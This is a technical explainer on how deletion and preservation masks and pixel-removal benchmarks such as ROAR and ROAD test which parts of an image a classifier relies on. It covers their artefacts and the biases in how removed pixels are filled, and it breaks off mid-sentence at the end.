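The most direct way to find out whether a classifier used the rot on a tomato is to remove the rot from the photograph and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus did something similar in 2013 with a method called occlusion, which involves sliding a grey square across a picture and recording how the output changes. Fong and Vedaldi describe the version they used for comparison in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*. Their square is 35 by 35 pixels, has the average colour, and moves eight pixels at a time, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture takes 784 runs.

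An occlusion map is easy to interpret because each value is the measured effect of covering part of the image. But the square has a fixed size and shape and covers only one place at a time, so the map misses rot in two patches when either patch alone is enough for the classification. Testing pairs of squares would take about 300,000 runs, and larger groups would soon take too many to be practical. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used gradient descent to search for the region to delete.

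### The deletion game and the preservation game

The search adjusts a deletion mask *m*, whose values run from 0 for a pixel that disappears to 1 for one that stays. Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways to make pixels disappear. Two of them fade the pixel into a constant colour or into random noise:

$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,b(u)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, *u* is a pixel and *b* is the filling. The third blurs the picture around *u* with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$, where $\sigma_0$ is 10 pixels. The 2017 paper prints this width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that are meant to stay. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, correctly make the width increase as $m(u)$ falls.

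The aim of the *deletion game* is to remove as little as possible while making the score $f_c$ of class *c* collapse:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

The first term adds up how much the mask removes, and λ is the price of removing one pixel. In the *preservation game*, the aim is to keep as little as possible while the score stays high:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

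The two games can give different answers. Take the function min(1, $x_1 + x_2$) again, with rot in both patches and λ = 0.1:

| Patches kept | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| One | 1.1 | **−0.9** |
| Neither | **0.2** | 0.0 |

When either of two patches is enough to keep the classifier's score up, the deletion game removes both, while the preservation game keeps only one, and it can be either one. Deletion finds what the score depends on, while preservation finds something that is enough by itself. Fong and Vedaldi blur this distinction when they call the parts found by their deletion masks, such as the face of a Pekinese dog, "minimally sufficient".

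In this example, a gradient search that starts from the untouched picture makes no progress, because the score is flat there. The starting mask matters for real networks too. Fong and Vedaldi tried several and got the best results from a mask that already hid most of the object. Their program tests circles of increasing size in the middle of the picture and starts from the smallest one that lowers the score 99% as much as blurring the whole picture does. It then improves the mask in 300 steps.

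Fong and Vedaldi mostly used the deletion game because its masks looked better. A picture nearly always contains some evidence for the class that the search can remove. But if the classifier barely recognises the object, the preservation game has to raise a low score, and they suspected this was hard to do without introducing artefacts.

### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

The deletion game gives strange results when it has too few restrictions. In one photograph, Fong and Vedaldi's mask had elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised a picture it had classified with high confidence. In another, the search put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole, which would have been the natural way to remove the evidence.

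A mask with a separate value for every pixel has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, and the gradient shows how to change each one to lower the score. Adversarial attacks use the same information. The mask can only fade pixels into the filling, but this can still create new patterns. For example, fading selected parts of a bright sky into a darker average colour leaves dark marks. Constant colours and noise make this easier than blur does because they create sharper contrasts.

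The marks in the sky do show that this edit makes the network fail. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts are informative, but they want to know how the network behaves in normal use.

Fong and Vedaldi restricted the search in four ways, the first of which is jitter. At each step, the program shifts the picture by a few pixels while the mask stays fixed, and the search minimises the average score over these shifts. A swirl that follows the rim exactly no longer fits after a shift, but a patch that covers the whole cup still covers most of it. They justify jitter by treating explanations as predictors. A good rule should generalise, so its success shouldn't depend on the details of one mask.

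The second is a total-variation penalty, which increases with the differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the power β = 3, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add only 0.06 altogether. Gentle slopes therefore add little, and a fine pattern that jumps up and down adds a lot. This penalty is probably not enough by itself, since the settings listed for the mask with the marks in the sky already include it at its usual weight.

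A low-resolution mask removes most of the search's freedom. The program adjusts a grid of only 28 by 28 values, enlarges it eightfold and smooths the result, which leaves 784 numbers instead of 50,000. Finally, blur replaces constant colours and noise as the usual way of deleting. The full objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);M))\bigr]$$

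where *m* is the small grid, *M* is the enlarged mask, ∇*m* stands for the differences between neighbouring values, and τ is the random shift. These restrictions make artefacts harder to reach, but a finished mask could still contain one. Fong and Vedaldi therefore ran separate tests on the masks.

### Testing the masks

If a mask works only because of its fine structure, it should stop working when that structure is gone. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further and applied a range of thresholds to turn them into plain on-or-off shapes. They used these shapes to delete regions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing each region with a constant colour, noise or blur, and measured the scores given by GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier. With all three methods, the scores fell quickly as the deleted region grew. This is good evidence that the masks don't depend on fine structure,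 or on blur in particular. It is weaker evidence that they mark the best region, because deleting more and more of any picture eventually lowers the score, and the test didn't include random shapes of the same size.

Fong and Vedaldi next compared their masks with other saliency maps. For each map, they drew the tightest box around the pixels above a threshold, blurred everything inside it, and looked for the smallest box that achieved a given drop in the score. On average, their masks gave the smallest boxes for drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. However, the test favoured the masks because they, unlike the other maps, came from a search for small regions whose blurring lowers this network's score.

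Two pictures show more clearly what a mask can add to a heat map. In the first, the network recognised chocolate sauce by its spoon. The mask drew attention to the spoon, and Fong and Vedaldi then confirmed the spoon's importance by blurring boxes around it and the jar.

The other is a photograph of a truck. Contrastive excitation backprop, a rival method that passes a class signal back through the network, highlighted the back bumper. But when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen with the help of their own mask lowered it sharply. It would therefore be wrong to read the rival map as showing that the network needed the bumper. The rise doesn't prove that the bumper counted against "truck", because a probability also rises when the logit of another class falls. The bumper might still matter in a picture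 where the cab was hidden.

Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to test a hunch that animals' faces matter more to the network than their feet. They took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes in which other researchers had marked the eyes and feet, and compared the mask values at those points. In all 76 classes, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet on average. The ratio of the mask values was 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison. Some of this difference could be an artefact of the method, because every search starts from a circle in the middle of the picture and feet are often near the bottom edge. A fairer test would also compare the eyes with other points at the same distance from the centre.

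The masks were sensitive to adversarial examples. Fong and Vedaldi made masks for ordinary and adversarial pictures and trained a second network to distinguish the two kinds using only the masks. It was right on 93.6% of 1,000 test cases, well ahead of the same detector trained on other saliency maps. They then deleted the region that each mask marked in 5,000 adversarial pictures. The classifier went back to the label it had given the unaltered picture in 40.64% of cases, and that label returned to its top five guesses in every case. The attack was a standard one not designed to evade the detector, so the accuracy is weak evidence of security. The results do show that a mask can reflect unusual behaviour already present in the picture, despite the restrictions on the mask's shape.

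### The pointing game

Researchers often test saliency maps by checking whether they highlight the right object. In the pointing game, a program finds the highest point of a map and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the chosen class. Fong and Vedaldi ran this test on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with the objects marked. A picture counts as difficult if the chosen class covers less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is present.

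| Method | Hits, all pictures | Hits, difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the centre | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 32.68% | 26.16% |
| Plain gradient | 36.40% | 28.21% |
| **Deletion mask** | **37.49%** | **30.64%** |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10% | 30.59% |
| Occlusion with squares of average colour | 44.50% | 36.45% |
| Occlusion with soft, blurred circles | 45.41% | 37.45% |
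| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95% | 41.99% |

In the pointing game, the masks beat the centre guess by less than ten percentage points. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected them to do well, because the deletion game finds the smallest important region, which may be a spurious cue. If the class is chocolate sauce, a map that correctly points to the spoon the classifier relied on counts as a miss. The pointing game measures agreement with human labels, so a high score is better evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful.

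That doesn't explain why the method did worse than occlusion, which tests nearly the same thing on the same network. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method produced poor maps for very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness. The measures that keep out artefacts therefore seem to remove some real evidence too. The masks also tend to have many pixels tied for the highest value. Fong and Vedaldi used the average position of these pixels to mark the object, but that position can lie between two parts of the object and miss both.

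Their masks did better at drawing boxes around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The error was 43.1% with the best of three ways of fitting the box, compared with 38.7% for the best rival. For this test and the pointing game, however, they had changed the settings so that the search suppressed the network's top five classes instead of one and the penalty for deletion was ten times as high. With the usual settings, the lowest error was 46.0%.

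### Fixing the area in advance

The need for different settings for different tasks reflects a deeper problem, which Fong and colleagues raised in 2019. The objective adds a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which are "not commensurate", so there is no common unit for weighing area against score. With the usual penalty of 0.0001 for each of the 784 cells, deleting another tenth of the picture is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than about 0.008. With the higher penalty, the threshold is about 0.08. The two penalties can produce different masks, and there is no clear way to choose between them.

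The 2019 method removes the trade-off by fixing the area. For a chosen fraction *a* of the picture, it looks for the mask that keeps the score highest:

$$m_a = \underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \Phi(m\otimes x)$$

In this paper's notation, Φ is the network's score, *m* ⊗ *x* is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred, |Ω| is the number of pixels, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks. The program repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest one that brings the score up to a threshold $\Phi_0$:

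$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. They usually set $\Phi_0$ to the score of the whole picture. Anyone can then check a claim such as "the network reaches its full score with 10% of the picture, but not with 5%", which does not depend on λ.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact area, so the program sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a row of zeros followed by enough ones to match the target area. For a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40%, the sorted values might be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, which the program compares with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, here 0.10. It pushes the mask towards the right area and its values towards 0 or 1. The program gives the penalty a weight so large that its exact value hardly matters.

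Smoothness is also guaranteed instead of encouraged. Ordinary blurring would smooth a mask but also pull its peaks below 1. Fong and colleagues use a *max-convolution*:

$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

A bell-like kernel *k* spreads each value of a rough mask $\bar m$ to neighbouring pixels, and every pixel takes the largest value that reaches it. A pixel that was 1 stays 1, and Fong and colleagues prove that the finished mask can't change more steeply than the kernel does. The search therefore cannot produce thin swirls.

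Fong and colleagues say that this removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. It does remove the ones that balance score, area and smoothness, but someone still has to choose the kernel width, the blur strength and the areas to try. The method's claim that no smaller mask reaches the threshold would also hold only if each search found the best possible mask, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

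With VGG-16, the new masks scored 51.5% in the pointing game on COCO, behind Grad-CAM at 54.2%. On PASCAL VOC, an easier collection where guessing the centre scores 69.6%, they came first with 88.0%. Since one mask has no single highest point, the program summed masks of four sizes and smoothed the result. The gain over the 2017 masks may come partly from this step and from the change of network.

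The same approach works inside a network. Fong and colleagues masked channels, each the output of one filter, instead of pixels. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a late layer of GoogLeNet were enough to reach the full class score.

### When part of a picture scores higher than the whole

Because the mask's area is set explicitly, Fong and colleagues could also test how the network's score changes as the mask reveals more of a picture. They expected the score never to fall, as long as each mask was the best of its size. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation pictures.

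The figure is less impressive than it looks because the test compared only masks smaller than $a^*$, the size at which the score first reaches that of the whole picture. If the test used the paper's standard sizes of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, a picture that reached the threshold at 20% contributed a single comparison, between 5% and 10%. One that reached it at 10% or less contributed none and passed automatically. The result shows that the score rarely falls before the mask reaches $a^*$, but the test didn't check larger areas.

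The score can indeed fall as the visible area grows. For a photograph of a porcupine, the network's score was higher when it saw only the best 15% or so, with the rest blurred, than when it saw the whole picture. A drop in a rival class's score may explain the truck's rise, but it can't explain the porcupine's, because the porcupine's score was a logit, which doesn't depend on the scores of other classes.

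Blurring the other 85% may have removed evidence *against* "porcupine". Such evidence seems to be common. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, tested several methods that give pixels positive or negative scores. When they replaced only the lowest-ranked pixels with values estimated from their surroundings, the average probability of the correct class was higher than for the untouched pictures.

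Alternatively, the mask may have found a quirk of the network. The search picks the highest-scoring picture from an enormous number of partly blurred ones, so it will favour anything that happens to raise the score. A sharp patch of porcupine in a blurred scene is unlike an ordinary photograph and can trigger an unusual response even if the mask is smooth. The porcupine example alone can't show which explanation is right. An engineer could learn more by blurring the background objects one at a time. If most of the rise came from hiding a single object, such as a branch, counter-evidence would be the more likely explanation.

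A region can be enough to produce the full score without being the region the network used. The network's response to the whole picture may balance evidence for and against the class, and a preservation mask shows only the evidence for it. If the tomato sorter labelled a tomato "spoiled" with low confidence, the mask could show the rot but hide the healthy skin that lowered the confidence.

### Several masks for one picture

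The two-patch example has more than one best preservation mask, and real pictures do too. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, used a small neural network to generate the masks. It takes a pixel's position and the desired mask area and returns the mask value at that pixel. Because the same network generates masks of every size, they grow smoothly as the area increases, whereas masks found by separate searches can jump from one part of the picture to another. But when they retrained the network from different random weights, some pictures got a mask that did not overlap with the first.

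They then searched deliberately for such alternatives by penalising overlap with earlier masks. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks covered parts of the boat, and later ones covered the water, sky and clouds. Across 752 ImageNet pictures, the average share of the mask that lay on the object fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. The later masks may reveal spurious cues that a single mask would miss, but they are also the most likely to contain artefacts, because earlier masks have already covered the obvious evidence and the search has to raise the score with whatever is left.

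A single mask doesn't show that the classifier ignores the rest of the picture. Trędowicz and colleagues found that in pictures of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, their masks usually settled on one or a few of them. If a mask covers only one of three rotten patches, the sorter may still have detected the other two.

### Newer ways to restrict the search

The later mask methods don't change the network, so its artefacts remain. The methods differ in how they keep the search for a mask away from those artefacts, and only some do so by restricting the mask's shape more tightly.

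Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, gave the mask more freedom than Fong and Vedaldi had. Every pixel has a weight and a width, and the width determines how far the weight influences the surrounding mask values. The objective rewards large widths but allows sharp edges where they help, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's enlarged grid of 2017 did not allow them. To compensate for the extra freedom, the method requires both that the kept part score high and that the removed part score low. For photographs, the search also averages over several fillings, so an artefact would have to work in all these conditions.

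Brinner and Zarrieß compared their masks with those of the 2017 method on 500 ImageNet pictures. They kept only the top 5% of pixels, then 10%, and so on up to 95%, and measured the average drop in the correct class's probability, where a smaller drop is better. They also repeated the test with those pixels removed, where a larger drop is better.

| Network | Method | Loss when keeping the top pixels | Loss when removing them |
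|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2017 masks | 0.260 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-101 | Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.196 | 0.612 |
| Vision transformer | 2017 masks | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Vision transformer | Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.139 | 0.596 |

The new masks were clearly better at keeping the score and slightly better at removing it. Integrated Gradients beat both in the removal test, with a loss of 0.641 for each network. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that this method often marks single pixels scattered over the picture, and that removing such pixels tends to make a classifier fail quickly. A method can therefore do well in a removal test by causing the kind of damage that the restrictions on masks are meant to prevent.

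Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, went the other way and reduced the mask to a single smooth outline. The distance from its centre to its edge in the direction θ is

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + s\tanh\Bigl(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Bigr)$$

The mask's outline is a circle of radius $r_0$ with *K* waves added to its edge, and *s* limits how far the edge can move. With *K* = 5, the whole mask depends on 13 numbers, including the two that place its centre. Karimzadeh and colleagues say that this avoids adversarial masks "by construction". The claim is fair for swirls and scattered dots, which this kind of outline cannot form. But limiting the mask's shape does not control how the network responds to it. If blurring a large round region triggers an artefact, this method can find it as easily as any other method.

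Restricting the mask's shape so tightly also excludes real evidence. Each mask is one piece without holes or deep notches, and Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it captures long, thin objects badly, so it would be poor at revealing that a network recognises chocolate sauce by a spoon. The search also compares the network's internal summary of the picture, rather than a class score, before and after masking, so it gives the same outline for "spoiled" as for "sound".

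On 100 ImageNet pictures and an ordinary ResNet-50, the older extremal perturbations had more of their mask on the object than the outlines did (0.806 against 0.779) and a higher faithfulness score (0.091 against 0.050). For DINO, a network trained without labels, the outlines had more of their mask on the object (0.814 against 0.758). It is unclear whether they were also more faithful, because their faithfulness score is 0.045 in the main results, the best of the five methods, but −0.033 in the version with confidence intervals (interval from −0.118 to 0.051).

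Trędowicz and colleagues restrict the mask's shape least. Their method, SEAMS, uses the preservation game with a separate value for every pixel, as the search that produced the swirls did, but with much stronger jitter. At each step, the program randomly crops, rotates and recolours the partly masked picture, and it fills the removed areas with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. A mask has to work under all these changes, but its success still depends on the filling. In ten test pictures, the average probability of the chosen class was 0.934 with blur around the mask but 0.682 with plain grey.

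If a mask exploits a quirk of one network, it should do worse on another. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. They kept the top 10% of pixels in 100 pictures, estimated the rest from their surroundings, and recorded the average probability of the correct class. Random pixels do well in this test, because a program can reconstruct much of a picture from scattered points, so the lead over random pixels is more informative than the raw figure:

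| Mask made on | Tested on | SEAMS mask | Random pixels | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 58.8% | 51.6% | 7.2 points |
| Vision transformer | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 53.6% | 43.9% | 9.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 67.7% | 43.9% | 23.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Vision transformer | 60.3% | 51.6% | 8.7 points |

The transformer's masks kept their whole lead on the other network, so they probably don't depend much on a quirk of the transformer. The masks made on ConvNeXt-Tiny lost nearly two thirds of theirs. The lost part may come from artefacts, or from real evidence that only ConvNeXt-Tiny relies on. The second explanation is quite possible, because the masks from the two networks overlapped very little, while repeated searches on the same network gave similar masks. Even a mask that keeps its whole lead could contain an artefact, since adversarial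 examples made for one network often fool others.

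## Which altered inputs give a fair test of a network

A program can't remove a patch from a photograph without putting something in its place. If the classifier's score then changes, the cause may be the loss of the original patch or the content that replaced it. For example, a black square over healthy skin on a tomato could raise the "spoiled" score because the square looks somewhat like rot.

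The problem extends beyond deletion masks. LIME greys out patches, Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and researchers often rank explanation methods by removing the pixels that each method marks as important.

### What to put in the hole

Every filling rests on an assumption about what counts as no evidence:

| Filling | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A constant colour | The network treats this colour as neutral | It creates sharp edges, or suggests a class |
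| Random noise | The network ignores specks | It adds a texture that ordinary photographs lack |
| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | Large shapes and colours survive |
| Generated content | The generator knows what could plausibly be there | The generator may paint the evidence back in |

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed generated fillings. They wanted to know what a classifier would answer, on average, if it could not see a region *r*:

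$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\bigr]$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the picture, and $x_r$ is a filling for the hidden part, drawn from the distribution of content that could plausibly appear with the visible part. Nobody knows this distribution, so the FIDO method uses networks trained to complete pictures. It gives each pixel a probability of being hidden and adjusts these probabilities while testing many random masks.

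One study compared six ways of filling in removed pixels on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. For each map, it cropped the picture to a box around the marked pixels, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the box's area minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the class, so it is low when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the object. The study also measured how often the box failed to match one that people had drawn around the object.

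| Filling | Crop score (lower is better) | Box error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Generator: variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Generator: adversarial network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The crop test uses no filling, so it gives generated fillings no built-in advantage. The adversarial network, the most realistic of the generators, had by far the best crop score and the worst box error. On box error, it did far worse than a fixed box in the centre of the picture (46.9%). Chang and colleagues had not expected small masks to match boxes around whole objects.

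They also saw more artefacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game. A search can lower one class's probability by raising any of the 999 others, so many more unnatural patterns can succeed. Fong and Vedaldi had suspected the reverse for objects that the classifier barely recognised.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the quality of its generator. A weak generator leaves smears or odd textures, and the classifier may react to them as it would to a grey square. But a very good generator can also produce misleading results. Suppose every spoiled tomato in the farm's photographs lies on the steel bench, but the classifier relies only on rot. A generator given only the bench will probably paint a rotten tomato on it. The classifier will then output "spoiled", and the bench will seem to be sufficient evidence. If half of a patch of rot is hidden, the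 generator may also fill it in, making the hidden half seem not to matter.

Sarpong and Commey describe a choice between two definitions of a missing feature. An interventional filling replaces the missing part of a picture with content from a fixed source, whatever the rest of the picture shows, while a conditional filling depends on the visible part. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. Interventional fillings test the network itself, but with unnatural pictures. Conditional fillings keep the pictures natural, but the results also depend on which things tend to occur together in the data. An engineer can be more confident about a region if it matters with both kinds of filling.

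### Missing patches that look like a crossword

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly classifiers react to the replacement itself. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and ran ResNet-50 on the results. As they blacked out more squares, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These answers make some sense for a grid of black squares, but not for the flatworm in one of the pictures.

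ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, its answers were largely unrelated to the original class. Other fillings, patch sizes and patch shapes led to similar conclusions.

A vision transformer allows cleaner removal. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers that includes its position, so a program can leave some patches out of the calculation. A transformer of similar size kept its original answer much longer as patches were removed, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Poolpol and colleagues also removed regions from the calculation in their 2026 test on breast MRI scans. This isn't possible with a convolutional network, because its filters need a value at every position.

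The bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain ResNet-50's predictions, filling the hidden patches with one of eight colours. The patches ranked most important varied so much with the colour that two explanations of the same prediction agreed hardly more than random ones would.

They next removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. For each network, they ranked the patches using four explanations: its own, that of a copy trained from a different random start, that of the other architecture, and a random one. For ResNet-50, about the same number of predictions changed whichever explanation they used. For the transformer, the most predictions changed when they used its own explanations. The ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its LIME explanations were worthless, since the blackened squares may have ruined the test as well as the explanations.

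Training can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, its own explanations did better than the other three. F-Fidelity, a framework from 2025, similarly fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked pictures before testing explanations on it. In both cases, the engineer tests a modified network instead of the one in use.

### Insertion and deletion curves

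*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most common removal tests. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by a saliency map, and plots the class's probability against the share of pixels removed. A good map should have a small area under the curve. If the probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as all the pixels are removed, the area is 0.5. If it falls steadily to 0 over the first tenth of the pixels, the area is about 0.05. The insertion test starts without the picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

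Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that, unlike the pointing game, doesn't depend on human labels, but they knew that whatever filled the rest of the image could create false evidence. For example, the classifier might label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background "balloon".

They therefore used a blurred background for insertion, which softens the edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the missing details from a small blurred region and its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier "as quickly as possible". This makes the test easy to pass for the wrong reason, since a map also scores well if removing its pixels happens to leave a confusing pattern of grey holes.

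*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better at deletion, while more spread-out maps did better at insertion, where they add useful secondary details earlier. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original picture, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it. This is a sensible reason to trust the start of a deletion curve more than its end, but deletion also leaves the picture full of holes after a few steps.

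### Retraining after removal

A network that has learned from pictures with holes should no longer find the holes strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
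3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the altered pictures were unlike the training data, not because information was lost.

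Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than random too, and for two of the three base methods it was worse than a single map. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, though they noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

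Like Shah and colleagues' retraining test of pixels with large and small slopes, ROAR measures what information is left in the altered pictures, not what the original network relied on. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows the difference. Each input is a list of 16 numbers:

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th of the 16 features. The label depends only on whether *z* is above zero, and only the first four features contain *z*, because $a_i$ is zero for the rest. All 16 features share the noise η, in amounts set by $d_i$, and each also has its own separate noise, $\epsilon_i$. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without *z* first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly shown that the ranking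 was bad.

But a least-squares model, which they used, generally gives the 12 features some weight because it can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them therefore harms the original model, but a retrained model can estimate the noise from the remaining four features. The ranking is a poor guide to where the label information is, although the original model did use the top-ranked features.

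### How the shape of a hole gives away the class

Oddly, removing "important" pixels can leave more information than removing random ones. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a likely reason in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the program paints it grey. The retrained network can then classify the picture by which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

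Rong and colleagues split the outcome of the test into three parts. *C* is the class, *M* is the mask, $x'$ is the altered picture, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The test should measure only the information about the class $C$ in the remaining pixels of the altered picture $x'$, which is $I(C;x'\mid M)$, where $M$ is the mask. The mask's shape can also leak class information, $I(C;M)$, into the result. Subtracting $I(C;M\mid x')$ can cancel this leak, but only if the mask is hard to recognise in the altered picture. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant value, a small network could identify them almost perfectly, so nothing cancelled the leak.

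To measure the leak, researchers trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, so ROAR puts real explanation methods at a disadvantage against random pixels. Its best-known finding is therefore much weaker evidence against gradient methods than it first appears.

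ROAD ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours average 90 and the diagonal ones 60, the new value is about 80. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing values together.

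Rong and colleagues then ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlations between the versions:

| Versions compared | Constant filling | Averaged neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
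| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the researchers filled removed pixels with a constant value, the ranking of explanation methods depended almost entirely on how they ran the test. Retraining made little difference with ROAD's filling, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. But agreement between versions of the test doesn't prove that they measure faithfulness, since they could share an error.

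### A bias towards blurred maps

They do seem to share one. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they revised in 2026, found that blurring a saliency map usually improves its score. Blurring takes only the finished map as input, so it can't add any information about the network. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

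$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

*Z* stands for the network and the explanation method, *A* for the original map, $\tilde A$ for the processed map and *X* for the picture.

They prove with a two-pixel example that ROAR can score a map higher after it loses information. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Depending on the network, the map marks the first pixel as more important half of the time and the second pixel the other half. After the marked pixel is removed, a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time. If a processing step replaces every map with one that always marks the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR therefore scores the new map higher, although it is the same for every network.

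In their experiments, Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to maps from three image datasets. Each filter was tested in 81 comparisons per benchmark, and a lower accuracy counted as an improvement:

| Benchmark | Taking the local maximum | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 improved | 76 of 81 improved |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 improved | 78 of 81 improved |

This doesn't by itself show that the benchmarks are wrong. Blurring can't add information, but it can average out speckles and so make the information already in a map easier to use. A comparison between two kinds of random mask is more damaging, because neither contains any information about the network. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks had these accuracies:

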